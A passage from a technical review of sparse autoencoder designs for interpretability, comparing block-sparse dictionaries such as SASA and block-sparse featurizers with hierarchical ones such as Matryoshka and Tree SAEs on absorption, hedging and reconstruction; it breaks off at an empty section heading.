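Reconstruction can be good in all three. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal sparse decoder with sufficiently distinct atoms achieves compact capture, but they found dilution in SAEs trained on language models. Dilution doesn't destroy the shape. Fel, Kowal and Byun note in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that an analysis after training can regroup the fragments, though this takes extra computation. Block methods try to group them during training.

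### How SASA chooses and limits its blocks

SASA, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi, divides its latents into blocks of $r$ latents each. It encodes an activation $h$ in three steps:

1. Each block $k$ has its own encoder matrix $E_k$, which produces $r$ scores, $u_k = E_k h$.
2. A gate keeps the $s$ blocks with the longest score vectors and sets all the others to zero.
3. Each remaining block adds $D_k u_k$ to the reconstruction, where the columns of $D_k$ are its atoms.

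Suppose two blocks have scores $(3, 0.1)$ and $(2, 2)$, and only one can be active. Their lengths are 3.00 and 2.83, so the gate keeps the first block, including the 0.1, and drops both 2s. TopK with two active latents would keep the 3 and one of the 2s. SASA also doesn't apply a ReLU, so the values in an active block can be negative.

Training minimises the sum of the squared error, the nuclear-norm penalty described earlier on each block's map $D_k E_k$, and an auxiliary term that trains unused latents to reconstruct the remaining error. The nuclear-norm penalty is meant to let a block use fewer than $r$ dimensions when its feature needs fewer. The nuclear norm equals the minimum of half the sum of the squared entries of $D_k$ and $E_k$ over all pairs of matrices with the same product, so the penalty acts much like ordinary weight decay.

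The penalty does this only partly. Dalili and Mahdavi trained blocks of ten latents on synthetic features of one to eight dimensions, and counted how many of each block's singular values were needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. For one-dimensional features, the penalty reduced this count from 7.1 to 4.2, though one would be enough. For eight-dimensional features, the count fell from 8.1 to 7.9. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%.

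In the synthetic data described earlier, a tight limit made TopK spread a 16-dimensional feature over 647 atoms. SASA covered the same feature with about two blocks of eight latents and explained 83% of its variance, compared with 47% for TopK. But on one-dimensional features with the same limit, SASA explained 92% of the variance and TopK nearly 100%, because large blocks use up the limit on latents that low-dimensional features don't need.

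The trained dictionaries also don't meet the conditions of the recovery theorem that the paper cites. In a GPT-2 SASA with ten active blocks, the largest cosine between two blocks was measured for pairs among the 500 most active blocks. The median was 0.13, and 0.16% of pairs exceeded 0.5. Eldar and colleagues' coherence condition depends on the pair with the largest cosine, and when that cosine is above 0.5, the condition guarantees recovery for only one active block.

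### A matched comparison on GPT-2

In their main experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three ordinary SAEs on activations from GPT-2 Small. Each dictionary had 24,576 atoms, with 120 latents active per token, and was trained on 300 million tokens. SASA's atoms were grouped into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token. The table gives averages over three seeds. The families are ten sets of related words, such as weekdays, colours and countries. The "CE score" measures how well GPT-2 predicts text from the reconstructions, with 100% for the original activations and 0% for activations set to zero.

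| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, average | 11.3% | 21.7% (TopK) |
| First-letter absorption, full | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
| Family absorption, average | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Family absorption, full | 10.9% | 25.0% (TopK) |
| Predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| CE score | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| Automated interpretation | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

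SASA roughly halved absorption, but its reconstructions lost 1.3% of GPT-2's predictive ability, compared with 0.3% for BatchTopK's. Its interpretation score was also lower than those of all three ordinary SAEs, which ranged from 86.3% to 88.4%. A judge that never predicted firing would score about 71%, so SASA beat that baseline by 12 points, while the ordinary SAEs beat it by 15 to 17.

Block 1473 in the GPT-2 SASA shows why blocks may be harder to describe. It fires on days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within the block. But the five texts that activate it most strongly all name a weekday, so an analyst who read only those would give it too narrow a label. The automated test also uses only the length of the block's activation and ignores where in the block it lies.

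SASA's advantage varied when Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the comparison for three dictionary widths and three values of L0. SASA had the lowest average family absorption in all nine settings, though by only half a point in one. It had the lowest full first-letter absorption in eight, but the lowest average first-letter absorption in only four. Its lead on that last measure was largest in the main setting. With twice as many atoms as in the main setting and the same L0, TopK's average was 13.2% and SASA's was 16.6%.

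Full absorption also favours SASA by construction, much as it favours trees. It requires every main latent to be off for a token, which seldom happens in SASA because, unlike an ordinary latent, a SASA latent is exactly zero only when its whole block is off. It also requires a single latent to supply 40% of the letter's direction, which is less likely when a block spreads that direction over six latents.

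The member test has a similar problem. It considers only latents that fire on at least half of a family's examples. A latent that fires only on "Monday" identifies a weekday perfectly, but it fires on about a seventh of the examples, so the test excludes it. The test therefore shows that SASA's family detectors keep more detail than ordinary ones, but not that an ordinary dictionary lacks the detail.

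### Equal reconstruction and smaller blocks

SASA's lower absorption could simply result from its worse reconstruction. In Dalili and Mahdavi's results for dictionaries of 12,288 atoms, SASA with 120 active latents has about the same CE score as an ordinary SAE with 30, so the two can be compared at nearly equal reconstruction. They also have similar numbers of active units, with 20 blocks for SASA and 30 latents for the SAE.

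| Method | Active latents | CE score | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| TopK | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| BatchTopK | 30 | 98.8% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 99.3% | 48.1% | 56.0% |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2% | 45.9% | 59.9% |

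In the upper half of the table, the Matryoshka SAE has almost the same family absorption as SASA, though its results vary widely between seeds. In the lower half, SASA leads TopK by seven points on absorption and two on member prediction. On first letters at the higher CE score, SASA has more average absorption than TopK (14.8% against 11.0%) but less full absorption (7.2% against 17.0%). So at equal reconstruction, SASA keeps only part of the lead it has in the main comparison, and it needs four times as many active values.

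Smaller blocks help to separate the effect of grouping from that of lenient scoring, because scoring a block of two as a whole can hide little absorption. In the main setting, reducing the block size from six to two raised average first-letter absorption from 11.3% to 13.9%, still far below TopK's 21.7%. Family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%. Blocks of two therefore kept about three quarters of the first-letter gain over TopK, but only about an eighth of the family gain over the Matryoshka SAE. The family gain depends mostly on larger blocks, which also benefit most from the whole-block scoring that Dalili and Mahdavi use only for families.

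Bigger blocks are not always better, even in that respect. With 12,288 atoms and 240 active latents, family absorption was 79% for blocks of two latents, 57% for four, 37% for six, and 50% for eight. At an L0 of 120, member prediction with up to 24 latents was 92.4% for blocks of two, 95.7% for blocks of four or six, and 91.4% for blocks of eight. The best ordinary SAE reached 84.5%.

Negative values could also explain the success of blocks of two. SASA allows them, while ordinary SAEs usually allow only positive values, and Nelson and colleagues found that allowing negative values was enough to improve agreement between seeds on Pythia-160M. A SASA with blocks of one latent would show how much negative values contribute without grouping, but the block-size experiment started at two.

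### Mistral-7B, and what the latest version no longer claims

On Mistral-7B, SASA had average first-letter absorption of 25.9% and full absorption of 4.4%, compared with 66.1% and 17.0% for a published ReLU SAE. The ReLU SAE had twice as many atoms, 285 active latents instead of 80, and twice as many training tokens. Any of these differences could affect absorption, so the result is weak evidence that the blocks themselves reduced it.

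Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether Mistral-7B uses the directions in its SASA blocks. They gave the model prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and edited the activation at "Monday". Removing the part of the activation inside the weekday block's eight-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, the total fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. The remaining probability may come from other blocks, or from information that earlier layers had already copied to later words.

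In the opposite test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun and added a vector, the average of the block's contributions. This raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%, and of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%. Vectors of the same length from other blocks raised neither probability above 12%. These are good results for a steering method, but the added vector is a single direction, which an ordinary latent could also supply, and the test did not include an SAE for comparison.

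An earlier version of the paper stated that SASA matches or exceeds standard SAEs with about half the training tokens. The latest version reports lower reconstruction quality for SASA in the matched test and moves the half-budget comparison to an appendix. In that comparison, SASA has a higher CE score on Mistral-7B (95.1% vs. 94.1%) and a lower one on GPT-2 (97.1% vs. 98.0%). Dalili and Mahdavi now state that their theorems do not prove that TopK training must end in a fragmented dictionary.

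The figure of the seasons in Block 1473 uses a projection that was fitted to place the twelve months at evenly spaced points on a circle in calendar order. The latest version explains this, but the earlier version presented the circular order as something the block had recovered. A linear fit of twelve points from six coordinates would explain about 55% of the variance even if the coordinates were random, so a roughly circular picture is weak evidence for a ring in GPT-2. The ring in the Mistral-7B block doesn't have this problem, because its projection was not fitted to the calendar.

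### Block sparsity as a model of the data

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from an assumption about how activations arise. They assume that each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, that each manifold lies in its own small subspace, and that Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added. Each block is active with probability $\pi$, independently of the others, and an active block's values are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball $B$ of fixed radius. For a known dictionary, the most probable code then minimises

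$$\tfrac12\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B)\right).$$

The logarithm compares an inactive block with an active block at a given position. All positions are equally likely, so the position does not affect the penalty. If a block is active 1% of the time and the ball has volume 1, each active block adds about $4.6\,\sigma^2$. Unlike this ideal penalty, the group norm also grows with the size of the values, but it is easier to optimise.

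The assumption that blocks switch on independently matters for absorption, because a child feature that never occurs without its parent violates it. The derivation therefore supports using blocks for rings and surfaces, but it gives no reason to expect that blocks will keep a parent and its child apart.

Fel and colleagues built three versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers. All three allow negative values.

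- The vanilla featurizer learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest score vectors. This is SASA's design without the nuclear norm.
- The Grassmannian featurizer makes the atoms within each block perpendicular and reuses the decoder as the encoder, apart from one learned scale factor.
- The group-lasso featurizer selects blocks by block soft-thresholding and adds the group norm to the loss.

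On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other known shapes, the matched block explained between 93% and 97% of a shape's variance on average, close to the maximum possible 99%. A single atom of a TopK SAE explained about 53%. Two other methods with multi-dimensional units improved when Fel and colleagues changed them to follow the same principle. One rose from 71% to 85% after they allowed negative values and selected whole blocks. The other, which treats each activation as coming from one subspace, rose from 38% to 88% when they added up several subspaces instead.

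The SAE's 53% is low partly because each atom was scored on its own. Fel, Kowal and Byun report that the featurizers still did better when the SAE could use as many of its best atoms as a block contains. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made a similar comparison in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They trained a Grassmannian featurizer and an SAE of equal size on 128 features, half straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present at a time. After training, they grouped the SAE's atoms by which ones fired together. The table gives the average share of a feature's variance that the best unit explained.

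| Unit scored | Features independent | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE atom | 36% | 36% |
| SAE atoms grouped after training | 65% | 59% |
| Block | 77% | 77% |

When features were independent, grouping the atoms of an already trained SAE closed about 70% of the gap between single atoms and blocks, so most of the apparent advantage of blocks came from scoring atoms in groups rather than singly. When features were correlated, grouping closed only 56% of the gap, because atoms of different features fired together and the method merged them. Training with blocks has a clearer benefit in that case. The correlated data did not include strict parent-child pairs, so we cannot tell from these results whether blocks prevent absorption.

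### Do blocks show that concepts have several dimensions?

DINOv3 blocks used only about three dimensions on average, as measured by stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's values divided by the variance along its strongest direction. For example, a block with variances of 4, 2 and 2 along three directions has a stable rank of 2. Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions, which may reflect the three-dimensional world that images show.

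A stable rank of three shows that a block uses several directions, but not that they belong to one concept, since three unrelated one-dimensional features in the same block would give the same value. Jerpelea and Ananthram observed this kind of merging on their synthetic data, where some blocks of three latents represented up to three separate lines. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three latents so that each feature could be matched to a block of the right size. All four selection rules failed because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

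There is better evidence that some blocks on DINOv3 correspond to a single variable. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects while moving a simulated sun around them. The norm of one block's values tracked the amount of light at every height of the sun, and the block responded to every object. Another block tracked the shadows. On ImageNet photographs, the best single block detected an object class better than the best single latent when equal numbers of blocks and latents were active. But the blocks had more active values, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping.

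Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks will suit language as well as they suit images. They suspect that the sum-of-manifolds assumption fits text poorly. They also suggest that hierarchical or overlapping features need other structures.

### Features that split across blocks

Even in favourable conditions, features can split between blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten Grassmannian featurizers that differed only in their seeds, with 256 blocks for 128 features. Lines, spheres, spirals and doughnut-shaped surfaces almost always had a block that represented them well. For other shapes, the number of blocks needed to capture 80% of a feature's variance changed from seed to seed. Sometimes one or two blocks were enough, and sometimes eight were not. Each feature fitted in one block in at least one run, so none was too complex for a block.

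Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not stop the splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature split. If features split only because the budget was too tight, allowing more active blocks would have reduced the splitting.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that had split a feature. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the feature around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces at first grew more alike, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, each covering a different part of the feature's variation. By then, removing either block increased the error. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand why this happens.

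In SASA's theorem for a single feature, the nuclear norm prevents such a split. It could not help the Grassmannian featurizer, because the penalty would be constant. Each block's atoms are perpendicular unit vectors, so its map is a projection with the same nuclear norm whatever subspace the block has learned.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the longest score vector to the shortest. It skips any block whose subspace overlaps noticeably with one already accepted, and records a win for the accepted block. Two blocks that share a feature therefore have to take turns, so each learns to represent the whole feature and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes a higher threshold, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, the share of curved features recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

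The rule could be harmful where features form a hierarchy. If a specific block includes part of its parent's direction, the two blocks overlap, and the rule would stop the parent from firing alongside the specific block, which is absorption. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not test this case. They did find splitting in real models. In featurizers trained on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, they had to switch off several blocks at once to remove most concepts.

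### Using labels to fill a block

Chang and Krutsylo also found that a block's capacity does not ensure that a concept ends up in one block. They trained vanilla featurizers on DINOv3. With 4,096 blocks of 12 latents, the best block reconstructed only 21% of the difference between an object and its background.

The GGF method keeps the same architecture but uses labelled outlines of objects during training. It initializes one block per category with the main directions of the activations on that category's objects. Two extra loss terms reward a chosen block for reconstructing the difference between object and background, and for firing in the right place. The share of this difference reconstructed by the best block doubled to 43%, while explained variance fell from 80% to 77%. With only the label-based initialization, the share was 24%, so nearly all the gain came from the extra losses.

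Some of the benefit extended to objects whose labels GGF had not used. When Chang and Krutsylo withheld half the categories, one block detected 66% of the image crops that contained a withheld object, compared with 57% for a vanilla featurizer. Both had false alarms on about 5% of other crops. AI judges also found GGF's blocks more coherent. When training used all the labels, they judged that 93% of pairs of a block's strongest regions shared a specific meaning, compared with 80% when it used only half the categories and 60% for the vanilla featurizer.

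Labels partly solve the problem of choosing groups, but they also change what the dictionary represents. An object category is a human concept, and DINOv3 may not represent it as a single feature. A block for everything related to dogs is convenient for finding dogs, but it may combine several features that the model represents separately.

### Blocks and single latents in a robot model

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with single latents under more equal conditions, in models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The ordinary SAE is the vanilla featurizer with blocks of one latent, trained on the same 52 million activations. Both methods allow negative values, so block size is the only difference.

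In the main steering test, the robot has to pick up one of two objects. An automatic search looks for the smallest set of blocks or latents that, when edited, makes the arm reach for the other object. The table shows the effect of editing the chosen sets in new scenes, as a share of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Each block has three latents.

| Edited activation | Blocks needed | Latents in those blocks | Effect | Single latents needed | Effect |
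|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Target position | 1.00 | 3.0 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The block method needs fewer units for the word and the image if each block counts as one unit. However, it needs more latents in every row, and it also transfers less well to new scenes for the camera image. Two other measures depend on the choice of unit in the same way. Switching off one block changed the arm's predicted position more than switching off one latent, and a linear probe read the robot's state more accurately from one block than from one latent, but each block supplied three values and each latent supplied one.

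Blocks have a clearer advantage in the robot's actual performance. In 60 trials with three pairs of objects, editing blocks at the object's name made the robot put the other object in the basket 56 times, compared with 45 for single latents. The block edits used 2.3 blocks on average, or about seven latents, while the single-latent edits used an average of 2.5 latents. A fairer test would also edit seven single latents, since the search stopped at the smallest set that redirected the arm's first predicted movement.

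## Trees of latents: parents, children and nested dictionaries

Blocks suit features that fill a plane, but absorption mostly involves a general feature and its special cases, and an analyst wants a separate latent for each. Researchers have tried to keep a parent latent active whenever one of its children is, by penalizing violations, by adding a gate to the encoder, or by training the general latents to reconstruct activations on their own (the nested loss). The nested loss has the best evidence that it reduces absorption, but it also tends to mix child features into the general latents.

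### Tree-structured dictionaries before SAEs

Jenatton and colleagues used the tree norm to learn dictionaries for small image patches more than a decade before anyone applied SAEs to language models. They fixed the number of atoms and the shape of the tree, then learned the atom at each node by alternating between finding the best code for every patch and updating the atoms.

They trained on 50,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, then deleted between 50% and 90% of the pixels in new patches and used the dictionary to fill them in. They compared each tree with an unstructured $\ell_1$ dictionary that had the same number of atoms, at most 401. They tried 21 tree shapes and chose among them on separate validation patches. The tree reduced the squared error by about 4% with half the pixels missing, from 0.193 to 0.186, and by about 9% with 90% missing, from 0.721 to 0.659. It helped most when the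 fewest pixels were left to determine which atoms to use, as one would expect of a rule that allows fewer supports.

They also learned a tree of 13 topics from the word counts of 1,714 machine learning papers. The root collected common function words, because a root that is active whenever any other node is active can hold only what all the papers share. The topics below it covered fields such as neuroscience and optimization. In a second test, a classifier was trained to distinguish posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a religion newsgroup. The hierarchy made the topics easier to read, but the tree and the unstructured dictionary were about equally useful as inputs to the classifier.

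These experiments show that a tree norm can organise learned atoms and improve reconstruction from incomplete data. They do not test whether a parent fires at the right strength when its child is present. Their codes also minimised the penalised loss exactly, which an SAE's encoder does not do. The SAE designs below replace the tree norm with nested losses, gates, greedy encoders or unequal penalties.

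### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and divides them into levels. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train it to reconstruct each activation from the first level alone, then from the first two levels, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

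$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ lists the sizes of the nested dictionaries. The encoder computes each latent's value only once, so a latent has the same value in every reconstruction that includes it.

The parent and child from the earlier sections show why this discourages absorption. The parent latent, with atom $p$, is in the first level, and the child latent is in the second. On the input $p + c$, the first level can reconstruct $p$ but not $c$, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the child latent absorbs the parent's direction and the parent latent does not fire, the full reconstruction is still perfect, but the first level's error rises to 2. Every other nested dictionary that includes the parent but not the child adds another such increase to the loss.

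The nested loss can still allow absorption in two cases. If absorption is only partial, of degree $\delta$, the first level's error is $1 + \delta^2$, so a little absorption barely raises it. An $\ell_1$ penalty would still favour that absorption, because the penalty falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$. If parent and child are in the same level, every nested dictionary contains both or neither, so the nested loss does not discourage absorption at all.

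Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on synthetic data with 20 features, some of which occurred only with a parent feature. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents did not fire when one of their children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, they still fired, and the atoms closely matched the true feature directions.

A small language model trained on children's stories gave a similar result. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and also a latent that fired on female names without such gaps.

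The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 500 million tokens and SAEs with 65,536 latents. The Matryoshka SAE had nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The table compares it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

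The Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction than an SAE with the same sparsity rule, data order and width. Bussmann and colleagues found that, at higher L0, Gemma predicted text about as well from either SAE's reconstructions. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. It also scored higher on SCR and TPP, but Chanin's audit of SAEBench later found those two metrics unreliable.

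Shorter training runs with different settings suggest that the nested loss itself causes the improvement. Using three levels instead of five improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten levels reduced absorption slightly but clearly worsened reconstruction and automated interpretation scores. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss also improved reconstruction and increased absorption. The number of levels and their weights therefore determine where the model falls between an ordinary SAE and one that strongly favours general latents.

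Matryoshka SAEs do not always have this advantage. On models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for, they did no better than other types, and slightly worse at high L0. In Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison on GPT-2, a TopK SAE had less average first-letter absorption than a Matryoshka SAE. Those runs had a narrower dictionary, an L0 of 120 and a different base model, and no one has established which difference matters.

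### Feature hedging

The first level of a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation with few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a dictionary this narrow mixes features, an effect they call feature hedging. When the dictionary has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated one, it can reduce its error by adding some of the missing feature's direction to the latent it has.

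Suppose a dictionary has a single latent and the inputs are $p$ alone with probability $r$ and $p + c$ with probability $q$. Let the latent's atom have length one and make an angle $\theta$ with $p$, tilted toward $c$. If the latent always takes its best value, the average squared error is

$$r \sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q/r$. The best atom therefore points exactly along $p$ only if the child never occurs. In one of the paper's toy experiments, the parent occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. The formula gives a tilt of 13 degrees, so the atom contains about 0.24 units of $c$ for every unit of $p$. The trained SAE learned a ratio of about a quarter.

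Hedging and absorption distort the parent latent in opposite ways. An absorbed parent fires too weakly, or not at all, when its child is present. The hedged latent in this example fires about 24% more strongly on $p + c$ than on $p$, so reading its value as the parent's strength gives an overestimate. The first-letter test cannot detect this, because the latent fires on every word it should.

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and requires hierarchical features, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and requires only correlated ones. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one acquires a negative amount of the other. In the toy experiments, a stronger $\ell_1$ penalty removed hedging for weakly correlated features but did not help with hierarchical or mutually exclusive ones. Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging.

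To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its atom should lose the part that a new latent now represents. They therefore measured how far the old atoms had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, compared with the space spanned by the same number of random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater at widths of 4,096 or less than in wider SAEs, but some remained at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on style sheet links in HTML. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in those links.

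The smallest nested dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma experiment had 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging was severe. But its latents also train as part of the larger dictionaries, which has the opposite effect of pushing them toward absorption. Chanin and colleagues propose balancing hedging and absorption by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy hierarchy of one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary worked better than equal weights and recovered the features almost perfectly. A weight of zero led to absorption, and a very large weight led to hedging.

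Chanin and colleagues then trained Matryoshka SAEs with five levels on Gemma-2-2B, using ten seeds for each setting. The best results on sparse probing and splitting came from giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which leaves the smallest with a weight of 0.32. Absorption stayed low. This is a useful improvement, but it works by making two errors cancel. The right weight depends on how often each child occurs with its parent, and they show that a single set of weights cannot always balance every parent-child pair.

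### Gating each child by its parent

*Tree SAE* adds explicit parent-child links between latents, which a Matryoshka SAE lacks. It divides the latents into two or four levels and gives each latent one parent, either a latent in an earlier level or an imaginary root that is always on. The encoder enforces these links with the gate described earlier, which sets a latent to zero when its parent is off. The loss is the nested one, with an error term for each level. The imaginary root adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the latents form many separate trees.

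With a gate, a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training and may die, a problem that a Matryoshka SAE does not have. The method reassigns dead children during training, at first every 3,000 steps. It scores each possible parent by the total reconstruction error on the inputs where that parent fires, since a high total suggests that more children would be useful. It then assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most error per child. For example, if two parents have totals of 12 and 5, the first two children go to the first parent, the third to the second parent, and the fourth to the first. Halfway through training, the remaining dead latents move to the root, where no gate restricts them.

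The procedure only partly prevents dead latents. In one experiment, almost no latents died with it, compared with 8% of third-level latents without it. But that experiment applied an additional loss for dead latents at every level, while the main runs applied it only at the first. *Tree SAE* lists a high number of dead latents among the method's limitations and suggests a softer gate to reduce it.

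#### Why firing together is not enough

Earlier work looked for hierarchies by checking whether one latent fires whenever another does. *Tree SAE* shows that unrelated pairs can pass this test. In one SAE, a latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens, including every token on which many specific latents fired, so it passed as the parent of all of them. In another, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" had three apparent children. Two responded to particular kinds of time words, but the third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent also fired weakly.

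The paper therefore adds a second condition, based on a linear probe trained to detect when the child latent fires. The probe's direction represents the child's concept, and both the parent's and the child's atoms must align with it. In the paper's tests, a pair passes if both atoms are among the five best aligned in the dictionary. Alignment alone can also pick the wrong parent. For a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better than the true parent.

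The two conditions filter out unrelated pairs, but they do not detect absorption. Suppose the probe points along $p + c$. The clean atoms $p$ and $c$ each have a cosine of 0.71 with the probe. If the child's atom has absorbed the parent and points along $p + c$, its cosine rises to 1 and the parent's stays at 0.71. The paper scores a pair by the smaller cosine, so the clean and absorbed pairs both score 0.71. A parent that fires at 0.01 also satisfies the firing condition. A high count of valid pairs therefore shows that the latents are related, but the parents may still barely fire.

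*Tree SAE* also offers a proof that the nested loss aligns parents with their children's concepts. The proof covers a single child concept and shows that a parent unrelated to it leaves a large error at the first level. But in that setting, the loss is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept itself, which makes the child latent redundant. A parent with several children has to compromise between their concepts, and this leads to hedging.

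#### Results on GPT-2

The main comparison used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, 500 million tokens and 24,576 latents, at four values of L0 from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had the same level sizes and nearly the same number of active latents in each level.

- On absorption and splitting, Tree SAEs scored close to Matryoshka SAEs, and both did better than TopK.
- Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than either.
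- Many more of their parent-child pairs met both conditions. The tree's own links were slightly more accurate than links found by looking for latents that fire together.
- Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they did not merely duplicate one another.

With 6,144 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs, and with 49,152 the two were about equal.

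Both designs use the nested loss, so the main comparison suggests that this loss accounts for most of the reduction in absorption and that the gate adds little. This is surprising because the gate should help on the first-letter test almost by construction. One explanation is that many word latents have some other parent or sit directly under the root, so the gate cannot stop them from absorbing the letter. *Tree SAE* does not report these latents' parents.

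The better reconstruction is also unexpected, because the tree rule cannot improve the best possible code at a given L0. Any code that obeys the rule is a valid code for a TopK SAE with the same atoms. The gain must come from easier training or a better encoder. A gate may help because it leaves a child's encoder to distinguish only among inputs on which its parent is active.

The top level of the four-level Tree SAE has only 1,536 latents, or 6% of the dictionary, but it supplies 21 of the active latents at an L0 of 32. Hedging was severe at similar widths in Gemma-2-2B, and *Tree SAE* did not test for it.

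### A small autoencoder under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies the gate to whole groups of children. Each top-level latent in the hierarchical SAE has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 "sublatents", which runs only when that latent is active. At most one sublatent per parent fires. This restriction suits categories whose members exclude each other, such as dog breeds.

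The design is based on Park and colleagues' finding about the geometry of language models. The vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus a second vector that separates corgis from other dogs, and for a given category these second vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Each small SAE therefore works in only four or eight dimensions. Since only 32 of them run on any input, the extra latents add little computation.

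To keep the parents meaningful, the loss includes the error from reconstructing with the top level alone, weighted by 0.1. This is another nested loss, but it puts much less weight on the inner dictionary than a standard Matryoshka SAE does. By Chanin and colleagues' argument, the lower weight should reduce hedging but also weaken protection against absorption. Nothing else in the design prevents a sublatent from carrying its parent's direction.

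Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations much better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. That comparison favours the hierarchical SAE, because 32 active parents can add 32 active sublatents, and a version with about 16,000 parents and 16 sublatents each has more than 260,000 additional atoms. A more informative result is that the hierarchical SAE roughly matched an ordinary SAE that needed four times the computation.

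The hierarchical SAE also had less first-letter absorption than the ordinary SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. In another test, Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary one. The improvement was similar for all six pairs of languages. If the underlying model uses the same features across languages, the hierarchical SAE tracks them somewhat better.

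The learned hierarchies are looser than the dog example suggests. One parent latent responds to marriage, and its sublatents respond to divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Divorce is related to marriage but is not a kind of marriage. A gate requires only that the parent fire whenever the child does, so the parent can represent a topic its children share instead of a category they belong to.

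### Choosing atoms one at a time

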